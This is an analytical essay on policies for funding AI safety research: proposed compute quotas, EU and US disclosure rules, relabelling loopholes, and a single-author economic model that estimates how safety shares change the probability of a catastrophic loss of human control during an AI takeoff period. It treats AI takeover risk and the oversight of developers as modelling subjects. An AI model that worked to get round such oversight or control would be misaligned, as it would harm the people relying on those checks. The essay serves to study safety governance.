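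The proposal would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The government could raise the minimum once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress. In the meantime, the proposal recommends a pilot at 5 to 20 percent.

Their ideal rule would cap the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors, at, for example, 1 percent per company per month, rather than fix shares. They concede that constant shares provide most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable. But a government could more easily misuse a risk cap against a company it disliked, because an assessor's bias is hard to prove. A monthly cap also gives companies little reason to fund alignment research that might take years to produce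 results, whereas a minimum share at least keeps money available for it.

### Time and thresholds instead of shares

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger from AI, because researchers can learn from present models both what works and what goes wrong. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of the day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more careful operations, interpretability and testing among his other intended uses for the time.

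A developer can give its safety team more compute before the next model by lengthening the time between models instead of raising the team's share. If total research compute stays fixed and the team gets 6 percent of it, waiting twelve months instead of six gives the team as much compute as a 12 percent share would over six months. The longer wait also gives people more time to think and review results, which a larger share of compute would not.

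In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one would let the authorities block the training or use of a model if its abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company that met this standard with few resources would not have to commit more.

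Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports another principle, under which a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build stronger ones. The wait would guarantee testers time with each such model before the company used it in its own research, although the company might still release it to customers sooner. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

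Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. These moves do not show how much compute the transferred staff will have.

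The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. The group now wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the group is right about how many years are needed, a 25 percent safety share would not be enough without a much longer slowdown.

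The Institute for Progress (IFP) would have the government wait for evidence of danger. It wants careful analysis to identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and where the thresholds should be. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute out of that research and into safety research, making society more resilient, or serving customers and building new applications. A company could therefore respond by selling more of its existing models and adding nothing to safety research. IFP accepts this because it considers wider use of present models valuable and does not want to slow AI progress without good reason.

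### The proposals beside published figures

| Source of the figure | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, proposed | at least 33% | AI research and development budget |
| AI Futures Project, proposed | 25% | All compute |
| AI Futures Project, proposed starting level | about 5% | All compute |
| OpenAI, pledged in 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | about 6% | Research compute |
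| The same week, restated | roughly 3.6 to 4.4% | All compute |
| Four developers, Glass.ai's 2026 count | about 3.4% | Staff |

The proposed starting level, 5 percent of all compute, is close to what Anthropic may already devote to safety. To reach it, Anthropic would have to raise its safety share by 14 to 39 percent, or by less if monitoring customer traffic counted as safety work. At the company's third-quarter rate of spending, the 5 percent would cost about $38 million a week and the 25 percent about $190 million.

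If Anthropic divides its research money the same way as its research compute, it would have to spend five or six times as much on safety to reach a third. No comparable estimate exists for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so a government that imposed a quota today would not know how far each company was from meeting it.

### What laws and agreements require

A rule can require a developer to have adequate safety resources, disclose what it does, or spend a fixed share on safety. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires adequate resources. Measure 8.2 of its Safety and Security chapter requires a developer's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. These resources, which include staff, money, information and compute, must be appropriate to the risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories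 can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

"Appropriate" is vague, and a company could defend almost any percentage as suited to its own models. But unlike a required percentage, the measure would let a regulator ask whether a team had enough resources to do its job. If a team responsible for testing a model had asked for 1,000 chips and received 100, the regulator could ask how the team was supposed to test it. Superalignment's refused requests for compute would have been relevant evidence under such a duty.

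American rules mostly require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and it counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as part of that consensus. None of the three appears to specify how many staff or how much compute a developer must devote to safety, though a company might need capable people to carry out its framework.

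SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise enforceable. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote a minimum safety budget into its framework would have to keep to it. The company could later remove the minimum, but it would have to publish and justify the change. OpenAI faced no such duty over its 2023 pledge.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. These measures all take staff time, but press accounts of the accord mention no minimum for safety staff or compute.

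Two bills before Congress would require AI developers to disclose more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It would make developers explain how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend incident reporting to models that companies use only internally. As described, neither bill would require developers to tell the government what share of their compute goes to safety.

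The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes going further by requiring published frameworks to meet minimum federal standards, with independent checks. Those standards could require adequate staff and compute, which would give American law a duty much like the European one.

### Relabelling and spillover

Requiring a fixed share for safety gives a company a reason to call more of its work safety research. The developer described earlier uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute for mainly safety work and 10 for mixed work. If a law demanded 15 percent, it could reclassify the mixed work and report 16 percent without changing how it uses its compute. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from other research, because most projects probably mix the two and the company knows far more about its own projects than regulators do.

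Even if companies labelled safety research honestly, some of it would also advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that using 25 percent of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as using an extra 5 percent for capability research. The real effect is unknown, and it would be larger if companies chose the safety projects that helped their products most.

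The effect of a quota then depends on where the extra safety compute comes from. Suppose a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. With the spillover, its capability research is equivalent to 51 percent of its compute. If a quota raises safety to 25 percent and the extra compute comes from capability research, that figure falls to 35 percent. If the extra compute comes from customers, the figure rises to 55 percent, and the developer's models improve slightly faster than before the quota.

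A minimum for safety compute may not slow capability research on its own, because the compute can come from customers instead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses a rule under which this happens. The AI Futures Project avoids the problem by adding the 70 percent minimum for customers.

That minimum should be easier to check, since answering customers and training a model look different from outside, but it has loopholes too. A developer could sell access to an outside company, which would use the model to attempt thousands of tasks, grade the attempts and sell the best ones back as training data. The developer would report all of this as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Companies could also produce training data in advance and save it until the limits ended.

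### When good projects are scarce

A quota could also force a company to spend more than its researchers can use well. The developer with $6 billion of research compute has 150 safety researchers and spends $300 million on their experiments, or $2 million each. Suppose it also pays its 1,000 researchers $1 billion a year, for a total research budget of $7 billion. A one-third quota would require it to spend about $2.3 billion on safety. If it added no safety researchers, each would have to use about $14.5 million of compute a year after salaries were paid, about seven times as much as now.

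In 2023 that would probably have been wasteful, because Leike thought no alignment method was ready to run at scale. That objection is weaker now that agents can run hundreds of experiments without supervision. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and the agents that attempted open research questions left more than half of their credits unspent. A sudden jump from 6 percent to 33 percent would probably produce many experiments whose results nobody has time to read.

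A slower increase would give teams time to hire, and they could carry unused compute forward. The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate compute to outside safety non-profits, which may have good projects but too few chips. A budget share like the one Bengio and colleagues propose has the advantage that the company could spend the money on people.

Even when compute is used well, safety research may not reduce danger by a predictable amount. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection it provides. A rule that fixes safety's share of resources makes the pace of development predictable, but even a high share doesn't guarantee a given level of risk, because the risk still depends on how well the research goes. A risk cap instead limits the danger and lets the pace vary, so weak safety research means longer delays.

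### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

To address relabelling, the AI Futures Project proposes judging safety compute by whether the company publishes what it does with it. By default, the company would have to release the code and results from every job that counted towards the minimum. If it used this compute to find a better training method, it would pay for the whole experiment and its competitors would get the method free, so it would do better to run the experiment on its own unpublished 5 percent. An auditor would then mostly have to check that the work was public, rather than decide whether each job was really about safety.

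This would discourage secret capability research, but it would not ensure that the safety research was good. A company could run one routine test over and over and publish every result. Publication might also help with this problem, because outside researchers would notice and object, but the rule would need to include a way to act on their objections.

A strict publication requirement could also make the work less useful. Some of the most relevant experiments use a company's newest models and production code, and the company will avoid such experiments if it has to release the details. The proposal would allow exceptions approved in advance, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities still became public.

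They consider a second design competitive with this one. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would adjust the minimum to account for that gain. This keeps sensitive work private, but it requires the difficult judgements that publication was meant to avoid. Auditors would need at least the sort of access that METR's researchers now have at Anthropic.

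A risk cap would measure something more important than a quota does, but it would be even harder to check. In Gan's comparison, a regulator enforcing minimum shares has to observe how a company classifies its compute and what safety research it publishes. To enforce a cap, the regulator has to observe the danger itself, which in practice means relying on assessors' estimates.

### Disclosure without a quota

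Fist and colleagues, who also wrote the IFP report, want companies to voluntarily publish much more about how they automate research. They would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to risk management, such as how a company handles incidents and what values it trains its models to follow. They think the commercial objections to wider openness are manageable, because leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts.

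Voluntary disclosure has so far produced a single estimate of safety compute, covering one week at one company. I think the law should require companies to report their safety compute and staff. These figures reveal little about how to build a model, and companies that devote a small share to safety have the most reason to keep it private. Lawmakers should not set a high quota until several companies have reported on the same definitions for a year or two, because before then it would mostly reward the company with the broadest definition of safety.

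A required report could state the developer's total compute, the chip-hours used for safety research, evaluation and monitoring, and what it provided to outside evaluators. It should also list the requests for compute that safety teams made and managers refused, since two teams that each use 4 percent of their developer's compute can have different needs. A team whose managers refuse half of its requests needs more chips, while one that gets everything it asks for may need more researchers or better ideas.

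## An economic model of who should pay for safety compute

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, first posted in October 2026 and revised in November, Gan asks which choice reduces danger more for each unit of service that customers lose. In the main case, the compute should come from customers, because slowing capability research makes them wait for better models. The answer can reverse for a developer that already puts most of its compute into research, as Anthropic may do.

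The paper is a single-author preprint, and its risk figures are assumptions. Gan takes the main figure, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the results show what would follow if that example were right. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output.

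### Compute, capability and danger

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. A regulator decides how one developer divides its compute during this period. Without regulation, which Gan calls "full speed", capability research (x) gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research (s) gets 5 percent and customers (i) get 45 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months.

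Capability, written F, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its monthly growth is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. Productivity rises tenfold over the period as better models speed up the research. The square root gives extra compute diminishing returns, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. Because total compute keeps growing, the period ends only 4.1 months late, at month 22.1.

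Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero and reduces all later danger. The chance of catastrophe in a given month, if none has happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the monthly danger of running a model of capability F. The second, k(F), is the danger of training a stronger model, per unit of capability gained. Slower research prolongs the first danger without changing the total amount of the second. Because e is about 2.72, each 0.69 added to S halves the danger at every later point.

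Adding λ over the whole period gives the cumulative risk H. The probability of catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of human control over AI, is P = 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk comes in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only about three months at full speed.

The regulator tries to minimize this probability within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the developer. The value of services grows with the square root of customers' compute, so reducing their share from 45 to 35.2 percent, a cut of more than a fifth, lowers that value by 11.5 percent, the most allowed.

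### What more safety compute buys

Knowledge grows each month by

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

where σ, set at 0.086, is the knowledge gained in a month when safety has its usual 5 percent. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this for other shares:

y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the share doubles from 5 to 10 percent, this half grows by a factor of 1.41, from 0.5 to 0.71, so y rises from 1 to 1.21 and learning speeds up by about a fifth.

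| Safety share of all compute | Learning speed, y(s) | Months of learning needed to halve later danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Even a developer that gave safety all its compute would learn less than three times as fast. No experiment supports this curve, and the real one probably differs between tasks. For example, Claude agents needed little compute to fix known safety failures, and on open research questions they did not use up their budgets.

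The formula also uses safety's share of compute and ignores the amount. At full speed, a 5 percent share is eight times as much compute in month 18 as at the start, yet it adds the same knowledge each month. That would make sense if safety experiments grew as fast as the models they study. Gan also tries a version in which the half of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of total compute. In that version, full-speed risk is 59 percent, and a 14.5 percent safety share reduces it to 35 percent.

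### How much the risk falls

If safety compute is taken from customer services and the safety share stays constant, that share can be at most 14.8 percent without exceeding the limit on lost services. By month 18, the developer has 2.11 units of knowledge instead of 1.55, which cuts the danger at that point by 43 percent. Over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

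Spending more of the safety compute early does better at the same cost to customers. A simple version gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3, at about month 12, then returns to 5 percent. A more detailed version, which changes the share up to 11 times, starts with more than a third of compute in safety and is back at 5 percent by about month 15.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe | Longest delay |
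|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% | none |
| Customers pay, constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | none |
| Customers pay, two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% | none |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% | none |
| Research pays, constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

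The last row applies only if customers could not use more than 45 percent of the compute.

Devoting compute to safety in the first months produces knowledge that protects against nearly all the danger still ahead. Customers also lose less if the compute is taken from them early, when the developer has less of it and its models are weaker.

The twelve-stage rule lowers the chance of losing control from 75 percent to 51 percent, which would still be appalling. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also tries 25 percent, which the rule lowers to about 14 percent. In both cases, the rule cuts the cumulative risk H by just under half. It lowers a starting chance of 10 percent, which is closer to what surveys report, to about 5 percent. Readers who reject the 75 percent figure can therefore still accept the proportional cut, provided they accept the model's assumption about how productive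 safety research is.

### Customers or capability research

Compute moved into safety produces the same learning wherever it comes from, but taking it from capability research also delays new capabilities. Gan compares taking compute from research with taking it from customers, starting from the constant rule of 50, 14.8 and 35.2 percent. Moving one more percentage point from research to safety would delay the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety knowledge would have that much longer to build up before each new level of capability, so moving a point from research would remove 25 percent more risk than moving one from customers.

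The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research frees up when the period ends. How much the wait for compute hurts them depends on whether they could use those chips.

If customers could use all the research chips at the end, their share would jump from 35.2 to 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for safety. Under the square-root rule, the services they receive would rise by 64 percent. Delaying a gain that large would hurt customers, so they do better if the compute for safety comes from their own share rather than from research. If the chips suited only training, customers would return to 45 percent and gain 13 percent. They would then lose little by waiting, and research should give up some compute for safety too.

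The break-even gain is 34 percent, which customers get if they receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period:

√(63.5 / 35.2) − 1 = 0.34

Above a threshold of 63.5 percent, taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, and below it the reverse is true. The threshold concerns what customers could use in the future, so it can't be compared directly with what a developer spends on them today.

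At this budget size, the timing of safety work matters more than which other work is cut to make room for it. Moving from a constant share to the twelve-stage rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points. Letting that rule cut research as well lowers it by at most another 0.9 points.

The choice of where to take safety compute from matters more as the budget grows, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left. Once the allowed loss of services passes 30.2 percent, the threshold exceeds 95 percent, and taking compute from research does less harm even if customers could use every freed chip. A constant safety share of 25 percent, taken from customers' compute, would reduce their services by about 25.5 percent. That is still within the range where the compute should come from customers if they could use every freed chip.

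### Why Anthropic's accounts changed the answer

A developer that uses more of its compute for research loses less time when research gives up one percentage point. With a research share of 65 percent, the delay falls to 0.09 months and the threshold rises to 97.4 percent. That is more than customers could receive, so the safety compute should come from research regardless of what happens to the freed chips. This holds once the research share reaches about 64 percent, a figure that is close to the 63.5 percent threshold only by coincidence, since the two measure different things.

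At least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 did not serve paying customers, which is just below the switching point. In the first half of 2026 the share was at least 73 percent, well above it. Gan concludes from the 2026 accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research, and from the 2025 accounts that strong demand made customers the cheaper source.

This conclusion is less certain than the gap between 62 and 73 percent suggests, because both figures cover more than capability research. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate of free use and roughly 4 points for safety research leaves 62 percent for 2026, which is again below the switching point. That figure still includes staff use. But all of these are minimum figures, so Anthropic's true research share could be above or below 64 percent. Gan accepts that it could be below.

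A second argument depends less on the exact share. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, yet it tells investors that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company already serves fewer customers than it could in order to protect research, partly to stay ahead of rivals. If so, a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would reduce research before limiting service to customers any further.

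For OpenAI, the same rule would have favored different sources in different years. Research's share was about three quarters in 2024, which points to research, and about half in 2025, which points to customers if they could use the freed chips. A law that always required the same source would suit some developers and not others, and a developer it suited might need a different source within a year.

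The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, and the square root is only one possible assumption. If value grew more slowly, with the fourth root of service, the threshold would be 240 percent and the safety compute should come from research. If value grew with the three-quarter power, the threshold would be 42.9 percent and the safety compute should come from customers, even if they could use none of the freed compute. Estimates of how customers respond to prices favour the fourth root, but they cover only the short run. Because this assumption alone can determine where the compute should come from, the model is a poor basis for a fixed rule until someone better measures how value grows with service.

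### How productive safety research is

Gan sets σ so that pausing capability research for a year at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is also the AI Futures Project's judgement, but the project gave it for a system of outside risk assessments and a risk cap. Gan applies it to a one-year pause, which builds into the model the assumption that safety research is productive.

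The next table shows what happens if the research is more or less productive while the underlying danger stays the same. Customers pay for the safety share, which is constant at 14.5 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with the larger share | Cut in cumulative risk H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the assumed value | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
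| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |

The risk at full speed also changes, because even the usual 5 percent share for safety research produces knowledge that protects later models. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, nearly tripling its share achieves very little.

Another of Gan's papers, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how demanding a strict risk limit would be. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as allowed under a risk cap of roughly 1 percent a month. To meet the cap, the developer would need to halve the danger 5.8 times, which would take at least 17 months even if all its compute went to safety research. If that research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no division of compute could meet the cap within the 30 months available.

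The answer to whether safety compute should come from customers or research is less sensitive to the assumptions, though it can still change. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the threshold falls only from 63.5 to 54.3 percent. At a tenth, it falls to 38.2 percent, and in both cases the compute should still come from customers. The answer depends more on how much of the learning needs dedicated compute. If nine tenths of it needed none, adding safety compute would achieve little, while slowing capability research would give all the learning more time. The compute should then come from research, regardless of how much customers could use.

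### What happens after the takeoff period

The main version of the economic model counts danger only until the takeoff period ends. Gan justifies this with the AI Futures Project's argument that an AI better than top experts and still under control could help align its successors. If that assumption fails, most of the benefit disappears. When the danger of running the final AI model continues at its full rate and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the 14.5 percent share reduces the probability of catastrophe from 99.98 to 99.25 percent. When the danger continues at a quarter of that rate, the probability falls from 95.6 to 84.7 percent. The threshold changes little, reaching at most 66.2 percent, so the economic model can still be used to compare the two sources when neither provides much protection.

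Assumptions about customers after the takeoff period can also create a gain that Gan calls spurious. In one version of the model, customers go back to 45 percent of compute even though they could use more. A developer that has nearly finished, and has moved most of its chips to customers, then serves them better than one that has finished. The best two-stage rule therefore delays completion for 9.6 months, and the probability of catastrophe drops to 38.6 percent.

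The model leaves out money. It values services with an index and assumes total compute grows at the same rate whatever customers receive, although developers buy chips partly with customers' payments. Gan replies that Anthropic procures most of its compute under commitments made years ahead, so lost sales would reduce its stock of chips only later. This defence is reasonable over 18 months but would be weaker for a rule that lasted five years.

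### When safety research also improves capabilities

To test spillover, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute also does as much for capabilities as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent then speeds up capability research by nearly 2 percent:

√((50 + 0.2 × 14.5) / (50 + 0.2 × 5)) = 1.02

The probability of catastrophe hardly changes under this rule, at 58.7 percent compared with 58.1. But customers get better models sooner, which makes up for part of what they lose. A regulator who knew this could ask for more safety compute within the same limit on lost services and lower the probability by another 5.4 percentage points.

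The regulator loses much less by not knowing how productive safety research is. Across the ten versions without spillover, one fixed rule comes within 0.15 points of the best constant rule for each version, because productivity doesn't change how much compute customers can spare for safety. So in this model, a regulator who could learn only one of the two before setting a safety share would do better to measure spillover. An embedded evaluator might start by checking which safety experiments later changed how the developer trains its products.

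### Developers in a race

The model has only one developer. The 12-month deadline represents a rival who never reacts, and the developer has no aims of its own and simply obeys the regulator. Models of races drop these simplifications but usually leave out customers.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model, from 2016, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which several firms compete to build transformative AI first. Precautions slow a firm down, so each firm can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer, which pushes its rivals to do the same. If there is a disaster, every firm gets nothing.

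In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

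In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both speed and safety. A cap on compute could therefore make development less safe in a market with few developers. The firms choose their split only once, so the model can't show whether safety work should come early.

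In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers in the same takeoff period. Each chooses its own research share, while the safety share stays at 5 percent. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three used the single research share that maximises their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

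The 69 months should not be taken as a forecast. By the model's formula, a period that long means giving capability research less than a tenth of one percent of compute, while total compute keeps doubling every six months for almost six years. Gan also adjusted the strength of competition until racing developers chose a 50 percent research share. With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that 50 percent share, so the finding that competition explains most of the haste depends partly on the assumed takeoff speed.

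A safety minimum reduces risk less in this race than a limit on speed does. Requiring all three developers to spend 25 percent on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and research held at 50 percent, the single-developer equations give about 46 percent. The difference suggests that racing developers respond to lower danger by speeding up.

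Competition also affects where a developer would get safety compute if the law let it choose. Taking the compute from customer service reduces sales but keeps new models on schedule, while taking it from research risks losing the lead. A developer might therefore cut customer service even when the single-developer model implies that the compute should come from research.

The race models differ on how much one cautious developer can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's calculations, competitors only partly match the slowdown, and whether they slow down at all depends on how the market rewards the winner. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is a small test, though outsiders would need to know its rivals' plans to see any effect.

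Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it can be in a firm's own interest to wait and learn from rivals' experiments. Firms may also release too early when being first is very profitable, and they become more likely to do so as their technologies grow more alike.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed as safety advances. When the firms are level, both pause if their models are only slightly beyond what is safe, and race if the models are far beyond it. A race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Summarising the paper, Gan adds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.
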